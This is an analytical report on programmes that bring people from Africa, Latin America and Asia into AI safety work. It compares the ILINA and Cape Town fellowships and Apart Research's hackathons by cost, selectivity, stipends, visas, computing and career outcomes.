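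Abungu told the 2025 students that the classes would refer most often to the United States and the EU. Some fellows chose subjects with a similar focus. JEPA Africa's *Amelia Midwa* describes a fellow who worked on AI and American tort law, which sets out when someone must pay for harm they have caused.

ILINA's suggested topics have since become more practical and more focused on Africa. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* included questions about how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risks from AI, and how those governments could influence AI development elsewhere. Three of the seven topics in the 2026 list, ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, are regional. They are advising African policymakers, adapting EU law to countries with less capacity to enforce it, and mapping how advanced AI could cause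 harm in the Global South. The other four are testing whether AI systems help people with manipulation, surveillance or biological weapons, protecting whistleblowers, regulating AI agents, and studying how existing legal doctrines apply to AI.

Fellows have good reasons to choose either kind of subject. The companies that build the most powerful systems are mainly American, so American law affects them far more than Kenyan law does. A fellow who knows American law can also apply for jobs at Western research institutes, but competes with thousands of American lawyers who are closer to the courts and companies. On African policy, a fellow in Nairobi has knowledge that most of the field lacks, though there are probably fewer jobs. Abungu has written about African policy himself, including in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a report he wrote with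 24 others.

ILINA said in 2024 that its alumni had gone on to GovAI's research fellowship, the AI Futures Fellowship and a training programme run by Animal Advocacy Africa. The last was a success by ILINA's aims at the time, but it added nobody to AI safety. Abungu later told donors that ILINA had also helped Africans get work at leading AI governance organisations. Neither account gives numbers, so the people who moved into these roles could be a handful or a large share of those ILINA has taught.

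The evidence that people around ILINA publish is somewhat firmer. Its website links to articles at two established policy institutes, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada. Abungu wrote at least one of them with colleagues. But he was already an experienced researcher, so his publications are not evidence of what the fellowship does for a new graduate.

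### The Cape Town fellowship

AI Safety South Africa, founded by Leo Hyams, ran the Cape Town fellowship. It was probably once called AI Safety Cape Town, an organisation that Condor Camp hoped would support its South African students. It may since have been renamed Cape Institute for Safe AI, because a donation page with that title has the same description, word for word, as the *AI Safety South Africa* page on the same site.

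The Cooperative AI Foundation provided money and oversaw the research. Partners also included the University of Cape Town and PIBBSS (now Principles of Intelligence), which runs fellowships for researchers who come to AI safety from other disciplines.

In September 2025 the UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised 12 fellowship places for people at any career stage, from outstanding undergraduates to professors. AI Safety South Africa told donors on Manifund that more than 1,000 people had applied. Ten were accepted, or about 1 per cent. MATS, the field's best-known fellowship, accepted 4.3 per cent of its applicants in summer 2025, so by this measure the new fellowship was about four times as selective.

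The fellows worked from January to April 2026 with mentors at Google DeepMind, MIT, the University of Toronto and elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes three of their projects. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low built Habermolt, a tool for exploring whether AI agents can learn what people think and represent them faithfully in a discussion with other agents. Omer Abead designed a test of whether agents know when it is appropriate to share private information with one another. Akash Kundu worked on similarity-based cooperation, the idea that agents may be able to cooperate reliably if they know how similar they are. The fellows presented their work at a closing event attended by more than 80 guests.

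That account appeared in June, about two months after the fellowship ended, and describes the fellows' research rather than their next jobs. Two months would be too short to judge their careers anyway. The organisers are unusually well placed to measure the fellowship's effect later, because with about 100 applicants for every place, they must have turned away many people as good as those they admitted. They could follow the ten or twenty applicants who came closest to getting a place and, in 2028, compare them with the fellows.

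### What $20,500 a fellow pays for

AI Safety South Africa estimated the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow. It gave donors the percentages in this table, and the dollar amounts are calculated from them.

| Item | Share | Amount per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | 46% | $9,430 |
| Accommodation | 10% | $2,050 |
| Research managers' salaries | 9% | $1,845 |
| Fiscal sponsorship | 8% | $1,640 |
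| Buffer | 6% | $1,230 |
| Travel | 5% | $1,025 |
| Meals | 4% | $820 |
| Other overheads | 4% | $820 |
| Retreat | 3% | $615 |
| Computing | 2% | $410 |
| Office space | 2% | $410 |
| Memorabilia | 1% | $205 |

About two thirds of the money covers the fellow's pay, housing, meals and travel. The budget has no line for mentors, who presumably volunteered or had other funding.

The organisers aimed partly to offer a cheaper alternative to British and American hubs. MATS budgeted $27,000 in stipend and computing for each summer 2026 fellow, not counting housing, meals, travel and staff, so Cape Town looks cheaper. Computing accounts for about $11,600 of the difference and the stipend for less than $6,000. Much of the apparent saving therefore comes from a smaller computing budget, which has little to do with the cost of living in Cape Town.

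Money probably limited the number of fellows. The organisers had $30,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a conditional pledge of $100,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation when they appealed to donors, enough for six fellows. They wanted 12 to 15, because fellows learn from one another and a larger group makes a more useful network. The appeal raised $2,530, according to *Leo Hyams*, Manifund's record of his projects, about an eighth of the cost of one fellow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed, and the organisers ended up with ten fellows. Condor Camp's appeal for its South African camp had raised even less, which suggests that African programmes cannot expect much from the public and depend on a few large funders.

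### How many of the fellows were African?

The Cooperative AI Foundation lists the fellows' countries as South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, but does not give the number from each. According to *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a listing on the EA opportunities board, the organisers had promised that at least 30 per cent of fellows would be South African. If they kept that promise, three of the ten fellows were South African and the other seven countries had one each. Four fellows would then have come from Africa, only one of them from outside South Africa.

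Four in ten is far more than most alignment programmes seem to manage. But the reserved share was only for South Africans, which left out more than a billion people in the rest of Africa. Applicants from Kenya or Nigeria had to compete on equal terms with people from Oxford and Stanford, whom the organisers mentioned when describing how strong the applications were.

The fewer South Africans applied, the more the reserved share helped them. If 300 of the 1,000 applicants were South African, they would have won about three places without it. If only 50 were, three places gave each of them a 6 per cent chance, compared with about 0.7 per cent for everyone else. The organisers could show how much it helped by publishing the number of applicants from each country and how many of them passed each stage.

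The organisers of the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship also used a referral form that offered $200 to anyone who recommended a candidate who got a place. This could reach people outside the usual networks if, for example, a lecturer in Khartoum heard about it. But the people most likely to see the form are those who already follow AI safety, and the reward was the same wherever the candidate lived or studied.

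A worldwide competition has advantages for the Africans who get in. They work beside people from other countries, and a famous mentor may be more willing to join a programme that can choose from 1,000 applicants. Hyams said the fellowship had shown that Cape Town could run world-class programmes. If other funders and mentors agree, later programmes may come to the city and admit more local people.

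The next fellowship has already begun, and it is less clearly aimed at Africans. PIBBSS planned to bring about 20 researchers to Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027 for its first winter fellowship. It accepts people from all countries and aims mainly at those who have a doctorate or are close to one. PIBBSS announced no reserved places for South Africans. African universities produce far fewer PhDs in the relevant subjects than American or European ones, so this fellowship could easily have a smaller share of Africans than the previous one.

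ILINA gives every place to an African. The $20,500 that paid for one fellow in Cape Town would cover four of ILINA's 2026 scholarships of $5,000, not counting staff and mentors. But a Cape Town fellow got three months of full-time research and a mentor who might be at Google DeepMind, while an ILINA fellow works half-time and is usually at an earlier stage. ILINA is the better choice for a funder whose only aim is to introduce more Africans to AI safety. The Cape Town model better suits someone who is already a capable researcher and needs to work closely with people in the field.

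### Visas

An African who wins a place at a fellowship in Berkeley or London needs a visa that allows the work, and often an organisation to sponsor her. She must pay the fee, gather documents and wait for an appointment, which may be in another country if hers has no suitable consulate. For most temporary visas, American consular officers must by law presume that an applicant intends to settle in the United States unless she convinces them otherwise. Britain requires visitors to show that they will leave and can pay for their stay.

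A permanent job, a house or children at home help convince a visa officer that an applicant will return. A recent graduate living on short grants may have none of these, so the people whom fellowship organisers most want to reach often find it hardest to qualify. MATS now covers the cost of a US visa for fellows who need one, but an officer can still refuse the visa or issue it after a twelve-week programme has started.

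Some Africans cannot enter the United States even with good documents. In June 2025 the country suspended entry, with limited exceptions, for citizens of 12 countries, seven of them in Africa, including Sudan. The Sudanese fellow in Cape Town probably could not have taken up a fellowship in Berkeley without an existing American visa or a second passport. One of the organisers' stated aims was to offer an option to researchers who face restrictive visa rules.

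Visas can also keep alignment researchers from attending conferences, where they meet future employers and collaborators. Many of these conferences take place in North America or Europe, and each trip may require a new visa application. Abungu asked donors to pay for ILINA fellows to attend conferences, but travel funding does not help a fellow whose visa does not arrive. Fellowships could show how serious the problem is by publishing how many of the people they admit arrive late or cannot come because of a visa.

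Holding the fellowship in Cape Town fully removes the visa problem only for people who already have the right to live in South Africa. The organisers expected everyone else to come on visitor visas, which they would not sponsor, though they offered help with extensions. South Africa lets Americans visit for up to 90 days without applying in advance, but Nigerians and Sudanese need a visa first, so an American may find it easier than a Nigerian to attend a fellowship in Africa. The programme was due to run from 10 January into April, so a 90-day stay, ending at about 10 April, might not have covered all of it. PIBBSS offers letters of support for short-term visas, which may help at a consulate but are not sponsorship.

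ILINA mostly avoids the problem because its fellows work from their own countries. They face it later, when they apply for a fellowship abroad or want to present their work.

### Stipends

To compare stipends fairly, the table roughly adjusts them for how long people work. It assumes a 40-hour week for the full-time programmes and 20 hours, the minimum, for ILINA's project period. It includes a remote fellowship that the AI Alignment Foundation runs with AE Studio, which the company advertises in *AIAF Fellowship 2026*.

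| Fellowship | Stipend | Length | Approximate pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA, 2024 | $3,500 | 12 weeks, half-time | $15 |
| ILINA, 2026 | $5,000 | 17 weeks, half-time | $15 |
| Cape Town, 2026 | $9,000 | 13 weeks, full-time | $17 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | $15,000 | 12 weeks, full-time | $31 |
| AIAF, 2026 | $12,000 | 8 weeks, full-time | $38 |

ILINA's stipend rose by more than 40 per cent between 2024 and 2026, but the project period lengthened by about the same proportion, so the hourly rate hardly changed. The true rate is lower, because fellows also attend seminars and may work more than the minimum hours. But $15 buys much more in Nairobi than in Berkeley. The Cape Town fellowship and MATS also provide housing.

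Abungu appealed on Manifund for enough to pay each ILINA fellow $12,000 and cover some travel, so that ILINA's stipends would match those of other fellowships on existential risk from AI. Over the 2026 project period, that would be about $35 an hour, close to what MATS and AIAF pay. Some money seems to have come in, because Abungu asked how to have it sent to ILINA's fiscal sponsor. The total raised is unclear, but three months later the appeal still needed $79,950, enough for six stipends, to reach its goal. ILINA advertised a $5,000 stipend for the 2026 fellowship, so either it had set those terms before the appeal or the appeal had not raised enough to change them.

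Paying a fellow $12,000 may not be the best use of the money, since the same sum would pay for two fellows at $5,000 each and leave $2,000 over. More places would do more good if ILINA turns away strong applicants because it cannot afford them, but higher pay would do more if strong applicants decline its offers or leave halfway through for better-paid work. ILINA could find out which problem is larger by recording how many people decline a place and asking them why.

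Part-time work has an advantage for people who cannot take risks with their income. Midwa was a tax litigation intern at the accounting firm PwC in Kenya while she was an ILINA fellow, so she could learn about AI governance without giving up a conventional career. The Cape Town fellowship paid more, but someone with a job would have had to quit or get three months off, with no promise of work afterwards. Some of the young people Araujo described, who could not take that risk, may prefer ILINA's terms despite the lower pay. But ILINA fellows with a second job have less time for research, and they later compete with people who did it full-time.

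### Access to computing

How much computing a researcher needs depends on the project. A legal study or a mathematical paper about cooperation requires only a laptop. To test how a commercial model behaves, a researcher pays the company a small fee for each query, which can add up to thousands of dollars in a large experiment. Interpretability research usually means running an open model on GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation. Researchers anywhere can rent these by the hour over the internet if they have a good connection and can pay in foreign currency. Training a large model costs far more, and almost no fellowship can afford it.

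The Cape Town budget of $410 a fellow would have covered little of the more expensive kinds of work, and MATS allowed about 29 times as much. However, Lambda, an American company that rents out GPUs, supplied computing for the fellowship, so the fellows had more resources than the budget alone provided. Two of the projects that the Cooperative AI Foundation describes involved language-model agents, and the third was on a question in game theory, which needs much less computing. There is no sign that a lack of GPUs held these projects back, but the organisers may have chosen projects that suited the computing they had.

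A researcher's location is less of an obstacle to getting computing than to getting a visa. AIAF gives its remote fellows cloud GPUs and credits for commercial models, and a funder could do the same for a fellow in Nairobi. This would be particularly useful to ILINA's technical track, which advertises a $5,000 scholarship but no computing.

Computing is harder to get after a fellowship ends, when a researcher loses her credits and has to rely on her university or her own money. *Research & Innovation Focus*, from the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative, describes an African Compute Initiative that is expanding GPU capacity for AI safety research, among other uses. The university's African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security also offers computing to people who study AI risks in African contexts. That condition could exclude much alignment research, such as studies of how neural networks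 represent concepts, because it isn't specific to Africa.

### Distance from employers

Most of the field's employers are still in the Bay Area and London. The Cape Town fellowship partly made up for the distance, because each fellow had a mentor who could later recommend them. But most mentors worked in other countries. When it is eight in the morning for a mentor at the University of Washington in Seattle, it is six in the evening in Cape Town. A fellow who mainly meets a mentor by video also misses the chance conversations that can lead to a job.

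A researcher offered a job abroad faces the visa problem again. A British employer needs a government licence to sponsor a foreign worker, and many AI safety organisations are so small that they may not have one. Remote work can solve this, but it keeps her far from her colleagues.

The organisers also hoped to create careers in Africa. They wrote that demand for AI safety researchers was growing at the universities of Cape Town, the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch, and advertised possible positions at the Cape Town hub. The UCT AI Initiative lists research opportunities there for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. In South Africa an honours degree is usually a fourth year of study after a bachelor's, so three quarters of these openings are for people early in their academic careers. A Cape Town fellow who already had a master's degree could apply only for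 the doctoral place.

The hub's interests also differ from those of most alignment researchers, as it gives particular attention to harms that AI causes to women and girls, such as faked images and disinformation. It plans an honours course in technical AI safety, which could eventually supply South African applicants for fellowships like this one. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry fund the hub from development budgets. Because it doesn't rely on the EA-linked funders that supported Condor Camp and ILINA, it could continue if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities.

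AI Safety South Africa is another possible employer, but it is small. When it sought funding for the fellowship, it had $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support and $134,000 from the UK's AI Security Institute for research on evaluating AI systems. In March 2026, during the fellowship, it held a workshop at Stellenbosch with the university's Policy Innovation Lab to try to connect the country's researchers. The lab wrote that much AI safety research remained concentrated in a few American and European institutions. The next research job for most of the ten fellows is therefore likely to be remote or outside Africa.

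## Apart Research's hackathons for women and for the Global South

In a research hackathon, small teams choose a problem, work on it for a weekend and submit a short report. Apart Research, a nonprofit, has run dozens of them on AI safety since November 2022. It held one for women in March 2025 and another for the Global South in June 2026. Unlike the Cape Town fellowship, a hackathon can take hundreds of people, but it pays only the winners.

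### How a hackathon works

*Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, Apart's announcement of a 2024 event, gives a typical timetable. On Friday evening, European time, participants heard an expert talk and split into teams. They had until early Monday morning to submit a report, and the jury gave awards on Wednesday. People can take part online or at a site that a local group organises. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for more than 40 judges to score reports on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity.

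Apart invites the most promising teams to spend four to six weeks in its Studio, where they turn the weekend's project into a research proposal. They then work remotely and part-time for four to six months in the Apart Fellowship to turn the proposal into a conference paper. In November 2025 Apart Research told donors that it had built "a funnel with a wide entry and a narrow exit" and intended most people to leave after the weekend.

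Organisers expect hackathons to reach newcomers cheaply because nobody has to move, get a visa or take leave from a job to try research. Dozens of sites can also share questions, speakers and judges. Araujo ran an Apart hackathon on AI governance for about 30 people in April 2023, when he was at Condor Camp. In a comment on Apart Research's *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, he wrote that arranging the questions, speakers and judges himself would have been too much work. One Condor alumnus who had drifted away from AI governance led a team at the hackathon and used the project to get into a fellowship.

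Apart put the cost of a hackathon at about $12,500 for more than 300 people, or roughly $40 each. The Studio cost about $1,000 per person, and the fellowship about $5,000. In its appeal, Apart mentions free computing for fellows but no stipend. People who cannot risk their income can keep their jobs during the fellowship, but a fellow without a job would apparently need other support.

### The Women in AI Safety Hackathon

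Apart, BlueDot and the network Women Who Do Data held the Women in AI Safety Hackathon from 7 to 10 March 2025, the weekend of International Women's Day. 42AI, an AI group at the Paris programming school 42, reports in *Hackathon Women in AI Safety* that more than 350 people took part worldwide.

Teams chose between three tracks, each with a $600 prize. In the mechanistic interpretability track, they could develop tools to show what happens inside a model or methods for steering it. For the public education track, AISIG's *Hackathon*, a notice for the Dutch site, suggested games about AI safety and a mentoring platform for newcomers. The social science track covered the psychology of AI systems and their effects on society. The mix was sensible for an event aimed at women, since interpretability was the research interest most skewed towards men among MATS applicants.

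The organisers required no experience in AI safety and, unlike Athena, let men take part. This avoids the charge of unfairness to men, but a participant could again be the only woman on her team.

Apart does not seem to have published the number of submissions, the share of women or what participants did afterwards. Its other hackathons give a rough idea of how many submissions there were. An event on AI manipulation in January 2026 drew more than 500 participants and 70 projects. An earlier one, which Apart described in *Can startups be impactful in AI safety*, had 101 sign-ups and 11 submissions. In September 2026, 971 people signed up for a hackathon on AI incidents and teams made 234 submissions, according to *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026). At those rates, 350 participants would have produced between about 40 and 85 submissions.

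The only indication of the share of women comes from the Paris site. 42AI's registration page, *Women in AI Safety Hackathon*, lists 45 attendees, and 42AI names the 15 who submitted projects. Judging by first names, six or seven of the 15 were women, which is a higher share than among MATS applicants but still under half, despite the event's name. At a student hackathon in Chile that was not aimed at women, only 20 per cent of participants were women or non-binary, and the organisers wrote in *Chilean AIS Hackathon Retrospective* that they had no great ideas for improving this. The Paris event's name may have helped, but 15 people in another country are a very weak basis for comparison.

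Most of the Paris participants had never tried to write a research paper before. Only one of the five teams entered the interpretability track. The others worked on bias in CV screening, controls for medical chatbots, ways to identify AI-generated content, and AI in policymaking. The event gave participants some research experience, but mostly outside technical alignment.

Apart may not know how many women took part. The sign-up form for its *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026) asks about location, current job and experience of AI safety, but not gender. If the 2025 form was similar, nobody can tell whether women were more likely than men to drop out before submitting. An optional question about gender would fix this.

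Social events are a simpler way to bring women together. BlueDot reports that more than 30 women came to each of its last five events for women in AI safety, and that a graduate of its courses can plan one in under two hours. These events do more to reduce isolation than a mixed hackathon does, but participants leave with nothing to show an employer. BlueDot gives no figures on whether the women who came stayed in the field.

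### The Global South AI Safety Hackathon

Apart held the Global South hackathon from 19 to 21 June 2026, with support from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Local groups ran sites in 17 cities in Latin America, Africa and Asia, and teams submitted 216 projects. The organisers in Da Nang, Vietnam, wrote in *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* that the event was about "bringing the Global South into AI safety" rather than bringing AI safety to the Global South.

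Regional organisers chose their own subjects. The Latin American sites agreed on AI security, technical AI safety, responsible AI and governance. In its notice for Johannesburg, *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, AI Safety South Africa asked for policies and evaluations that dealt with the harms most likely to occur where Africans use AI.

Apart offered six $1,000 prizes, with three for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa. It also gave seven honourable mentions. The table groups the 17 cities by region, using the results list published by the Bogotá site's organiser. Teams reported their own locations, so some teams counted under a city may have worked from home.

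| Cities with a site | Projects | In the top tenth overall | In the top fifth overall | Prizes reserved for the whole region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America (7 cities) | 45 | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific (5 cities) | 52 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Africa (5 cities) | 32 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| All 17 cities | 129 | 10 | 30 | 6 |

Almost all of the other 87 projects came from people who lived elsewhere and took part online. Cities with a site produced 60 per cent of all projects and about 70 per cent of those in the top fifth, but under half of those in the top tenth and only two of the six winners, both from Bogotá. Mentors and meals at a site may help an average team finish a decent report, while the strongest teams manage without them. The people who worked alone at home may also have started with more experience.

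### Bogotá and Mexico

Jose Gelves, a political scientist who had never been to a hackathon, began organising the Bogotá site for AI Safety Colombia six weeks before the event. He describes the work in Gelves (2026), *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. He is almost certainly the Carreras con Impacto alumnus whose name also appears as Gelvez. In Mexico, six volunteers spent three months preparing simultaneous sites in Mérida and Guadalajara, which they describe in Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues (2026), *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*.

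| | Bogotá | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Applied or registered | 179 | 106 |
| Took part | 33 | 65, including 3 online |
| Projects | 11 | 19 |
| Projects in the top fifth overall | 6 | 1 |
| Prizes | 2 | 0 |
| Honourable mentions | 2 | 0 |
| Cost per participant | $104 | $35 |
| Cost per project | $310 | about $120 |

Gelves had room for about 40 people but accepted about 60 because he expected some to drop out, and 33 came on the Friday. Twenty-five of them submitted a report, although the Sunday was a national election day. Twelve of those 25 had worked until five in the morning. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, 2 had published work on AI safety and 9 had at most taken a course or read about the subject.

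One winning team from Bogotá assembled data on attacks that armed groups in Colombia carried out with modified commercial drones. The other Bogotá winner studied which steps in a model's written reasoning introduce social bias. A third Colombian team, working remotely from Cali, won with a project on what language models infer about Colombian identity. Colombian teams won three of the six prizes with 17 of the 216 submissions. One of Bogotá's honourable mentions was closer to alignment and examined why models become less likely to refuse harmful requests when they work as agents.

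The Mexican participants were mostly students or early in their careers, largely from two partner universities. None had published or done research on AI safety. Many arrived expecting to build a product, as they would at a commercial hackathon. The organisers discovered this during a three-hour practice event on the first day, so mentors had time to steer teams towards research questions. The organisers also ran talks in the months before the event and worked mainly in Spanish, and they believe both helped.

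Mexico's projects did worse than the event as a whole. Of its 19 projects, one reached the top fifth and four the top half, whereas 19 average projects would include about four in the top fifth and nine or ten in the top half. Montalvo and colleagues called Mexico's results notable given how new everyone was, and concluded that prior experience mattered less than they had expected. Mexico's below-average results count against that conclusion. Bogotá, which favoured applicants who had already engaged with AI safety, had more than half its projects in the top fifth.

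Bogotá's hackathon most likely succeeded because of how participants were selected. Gelves asked every applicant what problem they wanted to work on and how they would begin. He thinks the answers predict the quality of a project better than credentials do, but he published no comparison of the two. He gave most of the credit for the strong pool of applicants to his judges, though, who came from organisations such as OpenAI, Google and the United Nations.

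Bogotá is therefore the better model for organisers who want good research in one weekend, while Mexico is better for introducing as many beginners as possible to the subject. One of the Mexican projects, on how a middle-sized power can protect its sovereignty over AI, still won a place in the Apart Fellowship.

The difference in cost comes partly from the venues. Universities and a state innovation centre lent space to the Mexican organisers, while Gelves rented a house for about $530, where participants from out of town also slept. His biggest expense was food, at nearly $1,600. He used AI agents to build a website, find local WhatsApp groups and draft messages, and sent automated emails to about 50 professors. This outreach and posts on LinkedIn brought more than 3,000 people to the website. He also spent about $180 on LinkedIn advertisements, which produced one application.

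Some of Gelves's problems in Bogotá were easy to avoid, such as a dull opening talk and the lack of a participant list, which made it hard for people to find teammates. Others were similar to barriers in the earlier cases. His site had no computing credits, so teams paid for their own GPUs, and the internet connection was so poor that they used their own mobile data. The best technical mentors could help only by video, because most of Colombia's technical AI safety researchers live abroad.

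### Should places go to particular regions?

Reserving prizes guarantees that every region has a winner. This matters most for Africa, where none of the five cities with a site had a project in the top 5 per cent overall. Africa might have won nothing if Apart had given all six prizes to the highest-scoring projects, but its actual winner came from outside those five cities, and that winner's score is unknown. A local winner also helps the next organiser, because a student in Lusaka is more likely to try a hackathon if someone from a nearby country has won one.

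Another reason is that overall rankings can hide differences between judges. In *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, their notice for Bengaluru, Electric Sheep and Apart Research told teams to expect judges from organisations in their own region. If Latin American judges were more generous than African ones, Latin American projects would rank too high overall, and comparing projects only within a region would be fairer. Apart used a statistical model to correct for harsh and lenient reviewers at an earlier hackathon, but it is unclear whether it did so here.

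Even a single judge can be inconsistent. Schipper judged eight reports in September 2026, with an estimated 20 to 30 minutes for each, including written feedback, and found that his standard had dropped by three quarters of a level along the way. A project that barely made the top fifth could easily have missed it with another judge or on another evening.

The main argument against reserved places is that they make a prize less informative. An employer who reads "winner" on a CV cannot tell whether the project was among the best six of 216 or only the best in a weaker group. Some employers may discount every regional prize, including those won by teams that would have won without a reserved place. Apart could prevent this by also giving each winner's overall rank.

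Continents are also broad categories. All three Latin American prizes went to Colombia, which already had one of the region's more active groups, and Bolivia and Mexico got none. São Paulo had a project in the top 5 per cent overall but no winner. The division of prizes between regions looks somewhat arbitrary, since the Asian cities submitted more projects than the Latin American ones but had one prize fewer. Apart does not seem to have explained how it decided the number of prizes for each region.

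The case for reserving prize places is stronger than the case against, because a team that narrowly misses a $1,000 prize still has its report and can still be invited to the fellowship. Reserving fellowship places would be harder to justify on the same grounds, because they are scarce and someone who misses one loses months of research support. Apart has announced no regional quota for the fellowship.

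### From a weekend to sustained research

Very few people go from a hackathon to a research job. By November 2025, Apart had counted more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons, 105 fellows and 30 placements at other organisations. About 2 per cent of participants had become fellows, and 0.6 per cent had a placement that Apart knew about. The number who went on to research careers is probably higher, because Apart had kept little data on people at local sites, and organisers in Paris and elsewhere told Apart about several more.

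The people who have succeeded through Apart also tend to be unlike the students in Mérida. Apart seeks experienced people from science and engineering. According to Apart Research, a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics joined METR, an organisation that tests AI models, largely because of a hackathon. Another participant, Philip Quirke, worked in IT before he became a research lead. A hackathon can help such people change fields quickly, but a second-year undergraduate needs several more years of training, even if the judges rate her report highly.

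In 2023, Apart reported that participants rated their chance of a career in AI safety 9.15 per cent higher after a hackathon. If that figure meant percentage points, 5,000 participants would produce more than 450 additional careers, fifteen times the number of placements Apart could count two years later. Missing records could explain some of the gap, but participants who have just enjoyed a hackathon probably also overestimate how much it will affect their careers.

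The same caution applies to Bogotá, where 14 of the 16 people who answered a follow-up survey said they were trying to move into AI safety. Even if none of the other 17 participants were, that would be 42 per cent of the 33 who came, which is impressive for one weekend. But Gelves published the figure a month after the event and warned readers to treat it sceptically. He had also chosen people who were already interested, and many of them might have tried to enter the field anyway. Nine of the 16 were continuing their project or starting related work, which is better evidence because they were already doing it.

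Participation has since grown. Apart Research's *About*, a web page that seems to date from late 2026, lists more than 8,700 participants and 1,700 projects, but still gives the number of fellows only as more than 100. Apart had already told donors in 2025 that it was at capacity and could not support all its qualified applicants. More hackathons will therefore let more people try research for the first time, but will not necessarily produce many more researchers.

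Local groups could support some of the people Apart cannot take. In Bogotá, Gelves has held a reunion and individual meetings, and encourages participants to take BlueDot courses and apply for conferences. In Chile, many participants were eager to join an introductory course, but the organisers were slow to follow up and opened applications very late.

Gelves concluded that a lack of organisers' time had held his site back, not a lack of talent or money, because he did everything on nights and weekends around a full-time job. But he proposes funding to do the work full-time, so the shortage is partly one of money. The $104 per participant leaves out his labour, just as Mexico's $35 leaves out that of six organisers. Apart's budget better indicates what steady support costs. Of the $954,800 it sought in 2025 for a year of hackathons, fellowships and research, 73 per cent was for staff.

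## Outreach to researchers in India, China and other parts of Asia

India and China already train many machine-learning researchers, so organisers there can look for people with the technical skills and try to interest them in alignment problems. By contrast, organisers in Latin America and Africa spend much of their effort on beginners.

Gates's interviews suggest that many of these researchers emigrate, perhaps more often from India than from China. That would fit how outreach has developed, since programmes for Indians have mostly connected them with foreign courses, mentors and employers, whereas China has its own research groups.

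### Attitudes to AI risk by region

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (about 15 per cent) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares some of the answers by where respondents took their first degree. Some estimated when AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 624 who took their first degree in Asia expected this about 11 years sooner than the rest, of whom 499 took theirs in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere.

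The table's first five rows show the median probability each group gave to different long-run outcomes of such AI. The last row comes from separate questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity.

| Outcome | First degree in Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
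| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar | 10% | 5% | 5% (Europe) |

Researchers from Asia were somewhat more optimistic overall, but they gave a higher chance of extinction when asked about it directly in the survey. The difference in extinction estimates may be smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10 per cent.

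An early analysis of the 2022 survey found that researchers with first degrees from North America thought a very bad outcome more likely than those with first degrees from Asia or Europe did, and it described the North American group as more sympathetic to alignment research. Gates, in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, drew on that analysis without checking its results. The two extinction questions had only 149 and 162 answers that year, according to the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. If the regional mix was the same as in 2023, about 60 of the answers to each came from Asia and 40 from North America, and a gap of ten percentage points between groups of that size could easily be due to chance. The question about long-run outcomes had 559 answers, so the difference there is harder to attribute to chance. But in 2023 the median probability given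 to an extremely bad outcome was the same in every region.

These results give organisers little reason to expect researchers educated in Asia to be less receptive than others. They are only a rough guide, because "Asia" combines graduates from China, India, Iran and Japan, many of whom now live in North America. The regional figures also do not cover alignment itself. Across all regions, 54 per cent of respondents called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

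Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes a researcher who ignored her invitation to one such survey and suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69 per cent as likely to respond as the average author, but this hardly affected the results. Of these senior respondents, 59 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents. Another critic doubted that most respondents had analysed the risks carefully. That is a good reason not to treat their answers as forecasts, but outreach organisers mainly need to know what attitudes to expect.

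Gates's interviews are more useful for deciding what to offer researchers. Those who considered working on alignment wanted to know which problems were close to their own work, and whether their jobs left them free to take one on. Gates concluded that organisers should present concrete projects instead of general philosophical ideas. Interviewees at higher-ranked universities tended to be more sympathetic to the arguments about AI risk (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). This gives some support for starting at elite institutions, as organisers in India did.

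### Courses and placements for Indian researchers

A free fellowship for students at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi began in August 2023. BlueDot Impact's *IIT Delhi AI Safety Careers Fellowship* (2023) describes its weekly reading groups, guest lectures, hackathons and career advice. The organisers adapted BlueDot's course, whose first three weeks covered artificial general intelligence, rewards that fail to capture what developers want, and models that learn the wrong goal in training. People elsewhere had chosen these problems, though the students had the skills to work on them.

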